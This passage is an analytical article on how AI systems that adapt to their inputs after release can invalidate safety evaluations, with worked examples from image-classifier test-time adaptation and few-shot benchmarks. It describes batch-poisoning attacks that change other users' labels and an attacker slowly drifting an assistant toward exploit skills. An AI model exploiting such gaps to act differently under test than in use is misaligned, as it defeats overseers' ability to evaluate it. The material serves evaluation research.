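# Adaptation to unlabeled test inputs and the validity of AI safety evaluations

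## What a safety evaluation assumes about the system it tests

A safety evaluation is a set of tests that a developer, a government institute or an outside contractor runs on an AI system to judge what harm it could do. Pre-deployment evaluations use days or weeks of tests in a controlled setting to predict how the system will behave for months after release, with users and material the testers never saw. The prediction assumes that the system will answer in use the same way it did under test. That assumption is less secure for the many AI systems that change in response to their inputs. They carry a conversation forward, keep notes from earlier tasks, draw on document collections that grow, and in some research designs keep adjusting their own parameters. How much this matters for an evaluation depends on what changes, how long the change lasts and which inputs caused it.

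### What the tests decide

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two common forms of testing. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a score. Some use multiple-choice questions, and others use open-ended questions, with graders often scoring the answers against a rubric. In red-teaming, people or automated attackers search for inputs that make the system misbehave, and they can adjust their search to the system. Most automated tests measure capability, meaning how well a model performs given tasks, according to the best-practice document of NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes. Safety also depends on propensity, which is what a system tends to do. A model that could write working malware but refuses to is a different risk from one that complies. A standard measure of propensity is the *attack success rate* (ASR),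 the share of harmful requests in a test set that the system fulfills, whether or not the requests are disguised.

Companies and governments base release decisions partly on these results, as Bengio and colleagues note. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, describes one such decision. After additional cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra became the first model to reach the "Critical" level of the company's risk rules, which requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI also required an alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model acts as its developers intend, before Astra could be used more widely inside the company.

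The link between testing and release decisions is more formal in Europe. Developers who sign the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) agree to put a model on the market only if they have determined that its systemic risks, the large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models, are acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, treats the Code as a minimum standard that may shape expectations worldwide.

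The Code also defines what makes a result trustworthy. Internal validity means the result is accurate within the test setting. For example, the samples are large enough and no test questions leaked into the training data. External validity means people can use the result as a proxy for behavior outside the test. Signatories can support a claim of external validity by documenting where the test environment differs from the real one. They must also match the test conditions to the expected conditions of use, including the tools and surrounding software the model will have.

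Whether an evaluation result is valid for deployment depends on the decision it informs. Suppose a developer will release a chatbot only if it fulfills fewer than 5% of harmful requests, and the evaluation gives 2%. If the rate among real users is 3%, the evaluation was slightly off but the decision stands, whereas at 9% the developer has released a system that its own rule would have held back. The Code allows for some of this difference by having signatories add a safety margin, which accounts for things such as capability improvements after the assessment, and monitor the model once it is on the market. Choosing the size of the margin still requires some estimate of how much the system's behavior can change.

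### Frozen and adapting systems

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), Fazl Barez describes the usual sequence, in which developers train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and deploy it. An institute tests the same model that is released, so its report holds until the next version. Much of the paperwork around a model depends on the model staying fixed. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) lists what a released model file accumulates over its life, including a benchmark report, a red-team review, integration tests and often an external sign-off, all of which refer to one particular set of stored numbers. It concludes that the main drawback of learning after release is the loss of certification, and that computing time matters less.

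The assumption has a more exact form in a position paper of May 2026 by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*. They call it temporal and user invariance. Given the same input, the system produces the same distribution of outputs whoever asks and whenever they ask. (It is a distribution because language models choose their words partly at random.)

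A *frozen system* answers each input independently of the inputs that came before or alongside it, while an *adapting system* gives answers that depend partly on other inputs it has received. A frozen system can still respond to changes in its input. A thermostat, an example from *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), reacts to every change in temperature through a control rule that may never change. A frozen language model likewise gives different answers to different questions.

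The word "frozen" causes some confusion because engineers often apply it only to a model's weights, the learned numbers, often billions of them, that determine how a neural network turns input into output. Barez is right that a model with fixed weights does not learn from its users in the sense of changing those numbers. But a chatbot with fixed weights still adapts when it uses the previous nine messages to interpret the tenth.

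An external memory can greatly improve a model's performance without changing the model file. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested this with Mistral Large, whose weights anyone can download, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The models' weights were frozen, and the memory distilled each completed task into rules in ordinary language that the model could look up later. On the first trial, the versions with and without memory performed equally well. After that, success rates rose with memory as the store filled and stayed flat without it.

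The memory in that experiment grew from feedback, which consisted of verdicts of success or failure in one condition and corrections in another. Much of what a deployed system receives comes without feedback. An *unlabeled input*, such as an ordinary question, a photograph or a retrieved web page, has no correct answer or human judgment attached. Unlabeled inputs don't mark any answer as good or bad, but they carry plenty of information about which subjects come up, in what style, in what proportions and in what order, and a system can adjust to all of that. A system's *state* is everything in it that earlier inputs can change. *Test-time adaptation* is any change a system makes to its state, after training has ended, in response to the inputs it must answer.

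### Four places where the state can change

Pacchiardi and colleagues classify systems by which part changes when they adapt. Besides frozen systems, they distinguish in-context, storage-based and parameter-based learning, and one system can combine several of these. The scheme is meant for general-purpose models that read text through a context window, and they acknowledge that other kinds of AI may need different categories. It leaves out adaptation through normalization statistics, which matters mostly for image classifiers.

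Context is the material available to a model when it answers: its instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and the results of its tool use. It builds up turn by turn and disappears when the session ends. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) classes such changes as session-ephemeral because the model's stored parameters are the same before and after. Although temporary, accumulated context already degrades both the abilities and the guardrails of current language models, according to Pacchiardi and colleagues.

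External storage covers the files, databases, memory notes and document collections outside the model that it can consult in later sessions. Entries last until someone deletes or overwrites them. The *Six-Dimensional Taxonomy* treats an update to a maintained document collection as a change to the whole system, even though the model itself stays the same. Barez points out a practical advantage of external storage, which is that the operator can remove a stored document that turns out to be harmful. The operator does have to know which document to remove. Stored lessons can also remain in use after the model that produced them is replaced. In a further test for *Learning on the Job*, each of the two models worked from the memory the other had filled.

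Many neural networks rescale the values passing through their layers using normalization statistics, which are averages and measures of spread. These statistics ordinarily come from the training data and stay fixed, but some systems recompute them from the inputs they are processing, usually in batches (groups of inputs that go through the network together). If the system computes fresh statistics for each batch, the change lasts for one batch. If it keeps a running average, the influence of an old batch fades as new ones arrive, and the original values return only when the operator restores them. The answer to an input can therefore depend on the other inputs in its batch as well as on earlier inputs, which is why the definition of a frozen system mentions inputs that arrive alongside.

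Changes to the weights can last longest. *Test-time training* is test-time adaptation that updates the weights by gradient steps, which are small adjustments that each reduce an error the system can compute for itself, such as its error in predicting the next word of the prompt. Some methods discard the adjusted weights after each prompt. In others, the changes persist across sessions until later updates overwrite them or the operator reloads the original file. Reloading removes everything the system has learned since release. Removing one harmful change while keeping the rest is much harder, and Barez thinks nobody knows how to do it reliably.

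Most widely used language models do not update their weights in this way. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) attributes this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose old skills as it learns new ones. This tendency is also a safety concern, because a network can lose the effects of its safety training.

To *reset* a system is to return its state to what it was at release. Depending on where the state is kept, that means opening a new session to clear the context, emptying the store, restoring the statistics or reloading the weights. Context normally belongs to one user, but Pacchiardi and colleagues note that an operator can keep storage and weights either separately for each user or centrally for everybody. With a central store, one user's inputs can change the outputs another user gets.

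### Separating input shift from adaptation

A little notation makes it possible to say which part of an evaluation's error comes from adaptation. Let s be the state, x an input and y an output. The system draws its output from a probability distribution that depends on both the state and the input, and then updates its state:

y is drawn from p(y | s, x), and then s′ = U(s, x, y).

Pacchiardi and colleagues use nearly the same formalism, with an extra term for feedback from the environment. Unlabeled inputs bring no feedback, so the term drops out. Everything the system does with x to produce an answer is part of p. When inputs arrive in batches and the system recomputes its statistics for each batch, it instead updates s from the whole batch first, then answers every item from the updated state.

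A *stream* Q is the ordered sequence of inputs, or batches of inputs, that one copy of a system receives between resets. The copy starts in its release state s₀, answers the first input, updates, answers the second from the new state, and so on. The failure rate R(Q) is the average probability that an answer in the stream is a failure. The evaluator decides what counts as a failure. On a stream of harmful requests, it may be compliance, in which case R is the ASR. In a test for dangerous capabilities, it may be success at the task.

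Now let R₀(Q) be the failure rate of the same system on the same stream when it is kept frozen, with its state held at s₀ throughout. The difference R(Q) − R₀(Q) is the effect of adaptation on that stream. It is negative if adapting made the system safer and positive if adapting made it less safe. Any failure rate is therefore the frozen rate plus the effect of adaptation. Writing this out once for the deployment stream and once for the evaluation stream, and subtracting, gives

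R(dep) − R(eval) = [R₀(dep) − R₀(eval)] + [(R(dep) − R₀(dep)) − (R(eval) − R₀(eval))].

The equation is an identity, so it holds for any system and any pair of streams. It is useful only for separating two sources of error that need different remedies.

The first bracket is ordinary input shift, a problem evaluators know well. Users send different inputs from testers, and even a frozen system fails at different rates on different inputs. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense got it past a model's safety training. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats. Test inputs that better resemble real use will shrink the error from input shift.

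The second bracket is the adaptation gap, which exists only if the system adapts. It can make an evaluation too optimistic if the test inputs make the system safer in a way that deployment doesn't, or if deployment makes it less safe and the test doesn't reproduce that effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant with a memory would, if frozen, fulfill 5% of the harmful requests in a test and 6% of those that real users send. During the test, it meets several hundred harmful requests in a row, stores notes about them and refuses more often, so the evaluators measure 2%. In deployment, harmful requests are scattered among thousands of everyday tasks. The assistant stores notes about completing those tasks, and its rate rises to 9%. The evaluation therefore underestimates the deployment rate by 7 percentage points, of which 1 comes from input shift, 3 from adaptation during the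 test and 3 from adaptation in deployment.

Neither change requires an attacker. Pacchiardi and colleagues imagine a coding assistant that helps a security researcher with legitimate work and becomes fluent in exploit techniques as a side effect. They also imagine an attacker who deliberately produces a similar result through a long series of innocent-looking chemistry lessons. Because of possibilities like these, they want evaluators to test how a system changes during use, and Barez speaks of evaluations expiring.

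The adaptation gap is zero if the system does not adapt, or if it resets to the state s₀ after every input, so that R equals R₀ on both streams. It is also zero if the two streams change the state equally, with the same effect on the failure rate, because the effects then cancel.

The reset condition has to hold in deployment as well as in the evaluation. Many benchmarks put each question to the model in a fresh session, so they test a frozen version of a system that will adapt in use, as users' sessions continue and stored notes accumulate. Requiring the state to move equally in evaluation and deployment is also demanding, because its movement depends on the order, grouping and length of the input streams as well as their content.

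A deployed system usually runs as many copies, each adapting to its own stream of inputs, and R(dep) for the whole product is an average over all of them. This average can stay close to R(eval) even if a few copies with unusual users have drifted far from the system that was tested.

### A filter whose threshold follows its batch

The adaptation gap can arise in systems much simpler than a language model with a memory. One example is a content filter that scores every item and flags any that score above the mean of their batch. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for harmless items and 4 for harmful ones. In a large batch where a share h of the items is harmful, the mean, and so the threshold, is 4h. The filter misses a harmful item with probability Φ(4h − 4) and wrongly flags a harmless one with probability Φ(−4h), where Φ(z) is the chance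 that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z.

| Harmful share of the batch | Threshold | Harmful items missed | Harmless items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.004% | 48% |
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.02% | 34% |
| 50% | 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 3.6 | 34% | 0.02% |
| 100% | 4 | 50% | (no harmless items) |

An evaluator who tests the filter on balanced batches will report a 2.3% error rate on both harmful and harmless items, which is correct for those batches. But if ordinary traffic is 1% harmful, then out of 10,000 items the filter catches practically all of the 100 harmful ones and also flags about 4,800 of the 9,900 harmless ones. An attacker who can fill a whole batch with harmful items gets half of them through. The filter applies the same rule to every batch, and only its state, the threshold, changes.

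The frozen comparison holds the filter's threshold at 2, its value on a balanced batch. At that threshold, the filter misses 2.3% of harmful items whatever else is in the batch, because the harmful items themselves do not change. The adaptation gap therefore accounts for all 47.7 points of the rise in misses from 2.3% to 50% on the attacker's batch, and input shift accounts for none.

An evaluation can also overstate how many harmful items the filter misses. Test sets for harmful content often contain only harmful items. If an evaluator submits such a set as a single batch, the filter becomes a *transductive method*, one that uses the whole set of test inputs to predict the answer for each one. The measured miss rate is 50%, and the evaluator may well reject a filter that would have missed almost nothing in ordinary traffic. The filter's actual problem in ordinary traffic is false alarms,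 which never show up in this test because the set has no harmless items. Submitting the items one at a time does not help. The filter then takes its threshold from the single item in front of it, and it flags nothing because no score is higher than itself.

Testing the filter on the right items in the right proportions is not enough, because its error rate also depends on how the items are batched. When 500 harmful and 500 harmless items arrive in mixed batches, the filter gets 2.3% of them wrong. When the same 1,000 items are sorted so that each batch is all harmful or all harmless, as might happen if every batch came from a single user, it gets 50% wrong. Input shift between the two streams is zero, since they contain the same items.

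## Image classifiers that adjust themselves to each test batch

Some image classifiers depend on their test batches in much the same way as the filter with the moving threshold. Researchers published the best-known early methods around 2019 and 2020 to deal with *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. For example, a network trained on clear photographs makes many more mistakes in fog. Labeled foggy photographs may not exist yet, but the camera continuously supplies unlabeled ones, which test-time adaptation uses to adjust the network.

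The usual benchmark is ImageNet-C. It consists of the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, altered by 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, snow and fog, at five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C are made the same way from 10,000 small images each, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. Experimenters use the correct labels to score the classifier but not to adapt it.

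### Recomputing the normalization statistics

Many image networks contain batch-normalization layers. Such a layer works on one channel at a time, a channel being the output of one learned feature detector. It subtracts a mean μ from each value x, divides by a standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

x′ = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β.

Here μ and σ are the normalization statistics, which developers normally leave at their training values. Fog lowers a picture's contrast, which changes the mean and spread of the values reaching the layer. Subtracting the old mean no longer centers these values, and the later layers receive numbers outside the range they were trained on.

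Two groups proposed the same remedy in June 2020, which was to compute the statistics from the test images. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, blended the old mean μₛ with the mean μₜ of n test images:

μ̄ = N/(N + n) · μₛ + n/(N + n) · μₜ.

The same formula gives the variance. N sets the weight of the training data, as if they were N extra images in the batch. With N = 0, the layer uses only the test batch, and with a very large N, the network behaves like the frozen one. The method needs no labels or gradient steps.

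ResNet-50, a standard network with 50 layers, got 60.8% of the ImageNet-C images wrong when frozen. The error fell to 51.4% when its normalization statistics came from batches of eight images, and to 49.3% when they came from all 50,000 images with the same corruption. On the benchmark's scale, which divides a network's errors by those of the older network AlexNet, using all 50,000 images lowered the score from 76.7% to 62.2%. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) reached 60.3% on the same scale in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*.

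Schneider and colleagues concluded that benchmarks that test a model on one image at a time underestimate its robustness in many applications. A hospital scanner, for instance, may distort every image in the same way, so a classifier there can adapt to the distortion. The argument is sound for that hospital, where the adaptation gap means that the frozen test underestimates the classifier's robustness.

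But the benefit depends on the images having something in common. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions together, adaptation reduced the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%, since a single mean cannot correct for fog and noise at once. A service that pools scans from many hospitals could have the same problem. Nado and colleagues got somewhat better results when they mixed up to 19 kinds of corruption. Their adapted networks still gave confidence estimates closer to their real accuracy than the frozen networks did.

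Adaptation can also reduce accuracy when there is little to correct. On ImageNet-v2, a newer set of ordinary photographs collected to resemble the original ImageNet, Nado and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 62.0% to 58.3%, because the training statistics were already right and a batch of test images gives a noisier estimate of them. The effect also depends on the base model. When Schneider and colleagues adapted a large network first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, its score on the AlexNet scale, where lower is better, rose from 45.7% to 47.3%.

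### Making the predictions more confident

Tent goes further and updates some of the weights. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, started from the observation that a classifier's confident predictions are more often right, and that corruption makes its predictions less confident. They measured confidence by entropy. If the network gives class c the probability p(c), the entropy of its prediction is

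H = −Σ p(c) log p(c), summed over the classes.

Tent changes the network to lower the entropy of its predictions. A prediction of 50%, 30% and 20% for three classes has an entropy of 1.03, and one of 90%, 5% and 5% has an entropy of 0.39.

For each batch, Tent computes fresh values of μ and σ, as in the previous method, and makes its predictions. It then takes a gradient step that lowers the average entropy of those predictions, changing only γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the parameters. The new μ and σ are used for the current batch, but the new γ and β affect only later batches. Changes to γ and β persist, so they accumulate over the stream.

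Wang and colleagues compared the methods on the most severe corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, the error was 40.8% for the frozen network, 17.3% with recomputed statistics and 14.3% with Tent. On CIFAR-100-C, the figures were 67.2%, 42.6% and 37.3%. Averaged over all severities of ImageNet-C, Tent had an error of 44.0%, against 49.9% for recomputed statistics alone. A transductive, offline version of Tent, which adapts to the whole test set before making its predictions, reached 42.3%. This offline figure describes a classifier that has already processed every image it has to classify, which is true of few deployed systems.

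Entropy does not measure whether predictions are correct, so a network can minimize it by giving the same fully confident answer to every input. Wang and colleagues knew that a single image has a trivial solution of this kind, and they tried to prevent it by optimizing a few shared parameters over a whole batch. This safeguard does not always work. When a network trained on handwritten digits had to read house numbers in street photographs, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

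### Training on a task that supplies its own labels

The third method is slightly older and gave test-time training its name. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) gave the network an auxiliary task that needs no human labels. The program rotates an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network predicts the angle.

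The network's shared early layers split into one branch that names the object and another that predicts the image's rotation. Developers train both branches together on labeled data. At test time, the program makes randomly cropped and flipped copies of the incoming image, rotates them, and takes ten gradient steps on the rotation task to adjust the shared layers. The object branch then classifies the image from the adjusted features. The standard version discards the adjustment before the next image, while the online version takes one step per image and keeps the result.

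Test-time training helps when both tasks pull the shared layers in the same direction. Sun and colleagues proved for a simplified model that correlated gradients between the two tasks are sufficient for it to help, and their experiments on video frames agree with this. Test-time training raised accuracy on dogs from 15.5% to 21.6% and on ships from 66.7% to 77.8%. It made no difference for airplanes, which can appear at almost any angle.

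The online version's error averaged 20.4% across the 15 corruption types in CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, compared with 22.6% for a competing method that had the entire unlabeled test set during training. The standard version slightly reduced the error on clean images, whereas recomputing statistics increased it.

The standard version changes millions of weights for every image, but no image can influence the answer to another, so it is a frozen system as defined earlier. An evaluator can test it one input at a time, in any order. In the online version, earlier images can influence later answers. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C was still rising toward the end of the 50,000 images, so a test half as long would have given a lower accuracy for the same system.

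### Batch size, class mix and order

Sun and colleagues shuffled their test images "to avoid ordering artifacts", and Wang and colleagues also shuffled theirs. This is a reasonable way to compare methods, but it means the published error rates were measured on shuffled images rather than on images in the order a camera would capture them.

The effect of batch size depends on the method. With N = 0, recomputed statistics beat the frozen network only when batches had at least about 8 images, and the improvement leveled off at around 16 to 32. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) tested batches of 32, 128 and 512 on CIFAR-10-C in 12 combinations of corruption and severity. Accuracy with recomputed statistics rose with batch size in all 12 combinations, but Tent's did in only 5. In the other 7, Tent's accuracy peaked at 128 and was slightly lower at 512, for reasons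 the experiment did not isolate.

At least one recent method hardly depends on batch size. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) reports 43.5% accuracy on a set of drawings, sculptures and other artistic renditions with batches of one, 43.6% with batches of 128, and 41.8% without adaptation. Layer normalization also reduces the dependence on batch size, because it computes its statistics within each input. *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) tested Tent on networks with layer normalization and found that increasing the batch size from 1 to 16 made a large difference, but increasing it from 16 to 128 made much less.

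The mix of classes in a batch can do more harm. Suppose one channel responds to fur. In a batch of dogs and trucks, subtracting the mean leaves the channel's values positive for dogs and negative for trucks, so later layers can tell them apart. In a batch of only dogs, the subtraction makes the average value for dogs zero, which removes the evidence that they are dogs. *NOTE* (2022) describes this problem for streams in which neighboring inputs share a class, such as video from a car on a motorway that films one vehicle after another. Its method corrects the training statistics separately for each image instead of replacing them with the batch's statistics.

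LAME, another method from 2022, takes advantage of such streams. It adjusts only the network's output probabilities, pulling images with similar features toward the same class. This helps when many images in a batch share a class. But on CIFAR-100-C, *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) found LAME about half a percentage point less accurate than the unadapted network. The ranking of these methods therefore depends partly on how the evaluator arranges the test images.

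### What short tests missed

Early benchmarks reset the network to its original weights before each new corruption and severity, so each stream was only 50,000 images long. A deployed classifier may run for far longer. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) examined what happens over longer streams.

The longest standard test at the time joined the most severe versions of all 15 corruptions into one stream of 750,000 images. Press and colleagues generated streams of 7.5 million images. They applied two corruptions to each image and gradually faded one out while the other came in. To keep the difficulty steady, they measured a frozen ResNet-50's accuracy on every combination, then chose a sequence of combinations along which that accuracy stayed constant. They made 27 streams, covering three levels of difficulty, three speeds of change and three orders of corruption. They define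 a method as having collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the frozen network.

The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 on the older stream and on the long streams of medium difficulty.

| Method | 750,000 images | 7.5 million images |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Recomputed statistics only | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 7.7% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 1.1% |
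| EATA | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 38.9% |

ETA, which minimizes entropy but skips uncertain and repetitive inputs, is the clearest case. On the shorter stream it was more than twice as accurate as the frozen network and showed no sign of failing. On the long streams its accuracy was about 1%. CoTTA also collapsed, even though it continually restores a small share of the original weights as a safeguard. EATA adds to ETA a penalty for moving the weights far from their starting values, and it did not collapse with ResNet-50. With a vision transformer, a different type of network, its accuracy fell to 38.5%, below the frozen network's 42.0%.

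If the shorter stream is the evaluation and the long ones are deployment, ETA's failure rate rises by 42.7 percentage points, from 56.2% to 98.9%. The frozen network's failure rate rises by only 0.7 points, which is the input shift. The other 42.0 points are the adaptation gap. A longer test would have exposed the failure, but more realistic test images would have done almost nothing to predict it.

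Recomputing the statistics for each batch never led to collapse in these averages. Nothing carries over from one batch to the next, so errors cannot build up. RDumb, which Press and colleagues proposed, gets similar protection by running ETA and restoring the original weights every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. With ResNet-50, it beat every other method in the comparison.

The interval between resets has only a small effect on accuracy. In a tuning experiment, accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 steps, 46.7% at 1,000 and 46.4% at 2,000. ETA reached its best accuracy on a new corruption after only about 12,500 images, and its accuracy then declined slowly. This also explains why results on the early benchmarks looked so good, since 50,000 images after a fresh start cover the rise and only the beginning of the decline.

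Besides improving accuracy, regular resets help evaluators by limiting how long the classifier's state can drift. A test that runs for one full interval between resets covers the longest drift that deployment allows, though it still has to include the kinds of input the classifier might receive in that time.

### Settings chosen with labels that deployment lacks

All these methods have settings, such as gradient step size, and a bad choice can make accuracy collapse instead of improve. Press and colleagues varied EATA's threshold for ignoring uncertain inputs. At the highest value they tried, EATA's accuracy dropped almost to chance, while RDumb did not collapse at the same setting.

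A researcher can try several values for a setting, score each against the correct labels and report the best, but an operator with unlabeled data can't. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* compared settings selected without test labels to "oracle" settings selected with them. On larger batches of CIFAR-100-C and on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions, the settings selected without labels were fairly reliable but still performed noticeably worse than the oracle settings, and the ranking of the methods could change depending on how the settings were selected. A published comparison that uses oracle settings may therefore recommend a method that would not be the best one in practice.

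*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) had already suggested a fair procedure, which is to tune the settings on ImageNet-C's four reserved corruptions and then keep them fixed for every other test. Press and colleagues chose their reset interval this way. The procedure assumes that the reserved corruptions resemble those the model will meet in deployment, and nobody can check that beforehand.

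Benchmarks also tend to give methods unlimited time to adapt. *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation* fed images to the classifiers at a constant rate and counted the time each one spent adapting. Under these conditions SHOT, a method from 2020, beat SAR, a more sophisticated but slower one from 2023.

### Failures that persist in current methods

Researchers have since replaced many of the components that failed in these tests. Batch normalization seemed an obvious cause, and networks that use layer or group normalization, which normalize each input separately, do adapt more stably. However, *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) describes networks of both types that still collapse and assign the same class to every image. During the collapse, the gradients often explode and then shrink rapidly, which suggests that a few noisy images with very large gradients start it.

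*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found that accuracy still declines over long streams in several newer methods, even though they keep a slowly changing "teacher" copy of the network that should in theory prevent this. The decline occurred on artificial corruptions, artistic renditions and images from other visual domains. The paper also criticizes RDumb because its accuracy drops sharply after each reset. Press and colleagues had considered this drop minor because the network recovers within a few steps. Both views can be right, since a brief drop hardly affects an average over millions of images but matters to anyone who submits an image just after a reset.

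Resetting the network only when needed would avoid some of these drops, but it is hard to know when a reset is needed without labels. If a wildlife camera's classifier answers "deer" a thousand times in a row, it may have collapsed, or the camera may have taken a thousand pictures of deer. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) argues that a reset helps even when the classifier has not collapsed, because heavily skewed predictions produce biased updates whatever caused them. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) describes a program that keeps a bank of stored items, reclassifies them from time to time, and resets the network if too many fall into one class. In one of the paper's tests on corrupted ImageNet pictures, plain Tent correctly classified 69.8% of the brightened images and 1.5% of the foggy ones.

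### Inputs that change other users' results

If a classifier's label for one image depends on the other images in its batch, one user can influence the labels another user receives. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) showed in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* that, on ImageNet-C, an attacker who controlled 5% of a batch could make the classifier give a chosen wrong label to a particular image from another user in more than 92% of attempts, without altering that image.

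Ordinary robustness tests would miss this. They alter an image and check whether the classifier still gets it right, which makes sense for a frozen system, where an attacker can only use the image itself. Scoring inputs independently in clean batches gives the correct accuracy for clean batches, but it doesn't measure how accurately the system classifies an unaltered image when others in the batch are malicious. To measure that, an evaluator has to score the unaltered images while varying the rest of the batch.

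Wu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the network's current weights and could read the other users' images. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, considered this unrealistic for a cloud service. Their attacker knew only the weights from before adaptation, could not read anyone else's images, and had to share the stream with other users. Existing attacks did less damage under these conditions than the earlier work had suggested, so the 92% looks like a figure for conditions that favor the attacker. The risk is still real, because Su and colleagues designed an attack for the restricted conditions that did better than its predecessors. They also found that some common features of adaptation methods reduce the risk, including skipping low-confidence predictions during updates and averaging the weights over time.

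The operator can also prevent one user's inputs from affecting another's predictions. Methods that adapt to one image at a time and then reset are immune to this attack, as Wu and colleagues note, although they are usually less accurate. A possible compromise is to compute the normalization statistics once and reuse them. Nado and colleagues did this with the first batch of each corruption and lost very little of the improvement. If that first batch came from a trusted source, later users could not shift the statistics. The classifier would also stay fixed, and evaluators could test it in that form, until conditions changed and the operator had to collect a new batch.

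### From accuracy to safety

None of these experiments measured safety. The classifiers named objects in pictures, so they had no harmful requests to refuse and no dangerous capabilities for a test to find.

The objection is weak for some products because their classification errors are themselves harmful. Examples include a car that misses a pedestrian in fog, a program that overlooks a tumor on scans from a new machine, and a moderation filter that lets violent images through. If these products adapt by one of these methods, everything above applies to them directly.

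The dependence between test items and its consequences for sampling carry over to other systems. Evaluators usually calculate the uncertainty of a failure rate as if test items were independent. Nado and colleagues point out that predictions within an adapted batch are not, and conjecture that in the worst case the precision depends on the number of batches. With 10,000 independent test items and a failure rate of 5%, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points. If the items arrive in 20 batches of 500 and each batch succeeds or fails as a whole, the standard error is nearly 5 points, about as large as the failure rate. When adaptation accumulates over a stream of batches, even the batches are not independent, so the evaluator needs several complete streams. Press and colleagues ran one of their methods, SLR, on nine streams of equal difficulty and got an average accuracy of 22.2% with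 a standard deviation of 18.4 points.

The sizes of these effects do not carry over to language models. Language models generally normalize each input separately, so they have no counterpart to the dog in a batch of dogs, and most keep their weights fixed. These results don't show whether a chatbot would become more or less willing to help with a crime after a long stream of ordinary questions, and finding out would require measurements on chatbots.

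A loss of accuracy also doesn't show whether a system has become more or less safe. If adaptation makes a moderation filter label every input "harmless", the filter lets everything through, but on a balanced test set it scores 50%, the same as a filter that labels every input "harmful" and blocks everything. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a model damaged by adaptation can even look safer than the model its developers are about to release, because it will fail more of the tasks.

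## Benchmarks whose test items reveal how the test was built

A classifier that adapts to fog in ImageNet-C could do the same after release, because real photographs can be foggy too. But test sets also have patterns that exist only because of how they were assembled. A test set may have exactly as many cats as dogs, or hundreds of questions on one narrow subject. A system that adapts during the test can use these patterns, so its score may include gains that it won't have after release.

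### Equal numbers of every class

Few-shot image classification tests whether a network can learn new classes from a few examples. A typical task has five classes that were absent from the network's training. The network gets a *support set* of one to twenty labeled images per class, then classifies a *query set* of 75 unlabeled images. Inductive methods classify the query images one at a time. Transductive methods classify all 75 together, so they can use the way the images cluster. The best transductive methods have scored up to 10% higher than inductive ones.

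The standard benchmarks put exactly 15 images of each class in every query set. Veilleux, Boudiaf and colleagues (2022), in *Realistic Evaluation of Transductive Few-Shot Learning*, objected that nobody could know these proportions in practice without the labels. They also showed how two leading methods assume equal proportions in their calculations.

One of them, PT-MAP, fills in a table with a row for each image and a column for each class, then rescales it until all the columns have the same total, so in effect it assigns each label to 15 images. Suppose the query set contains 35 dogs and 10 animals of each other class. If only 15 images can be labeled dogs, at least 20 dogs get the wrong label, and accuracy cannot exceed 55 out of 75, or 73%, however well the network distinguishes the animals.

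The other method, TIM, has a softer preference for equal classes. It minimizes

L = CE + H(Y|X) − λH(Y).

CE is the error on the labeled support images, and H(Y|X) is the average entropy of the individual predictions, the same quantity that Tent minimizes. H(Y) is the entropy of p̂, the average prediction over the whole query set. This last term keeps the network from collapsing into a single answer for every image. But with K classes,

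H(Y) = log K − KL(p̂ ‖ u),

where u gives every class the same probability and KL measures how far p̂ is from u. Raising H(Y) therefore pushes the predictions toward equal class sizes. The term that protects TIM from collapse also commits it to the benchmark's proportions, with a strength set by λ.

Veilleux and colleagues replaced the fixed proportions with random ones from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate shares that add up to one. In their test setting, one class makes up more than 40% of the images in about a third of tasks. The table gives average accuracy on mini-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, for a ResNet-18 network with five labeled images per class.

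| Method | Equal class sizes | Varied class sizes |
|---|---|---|
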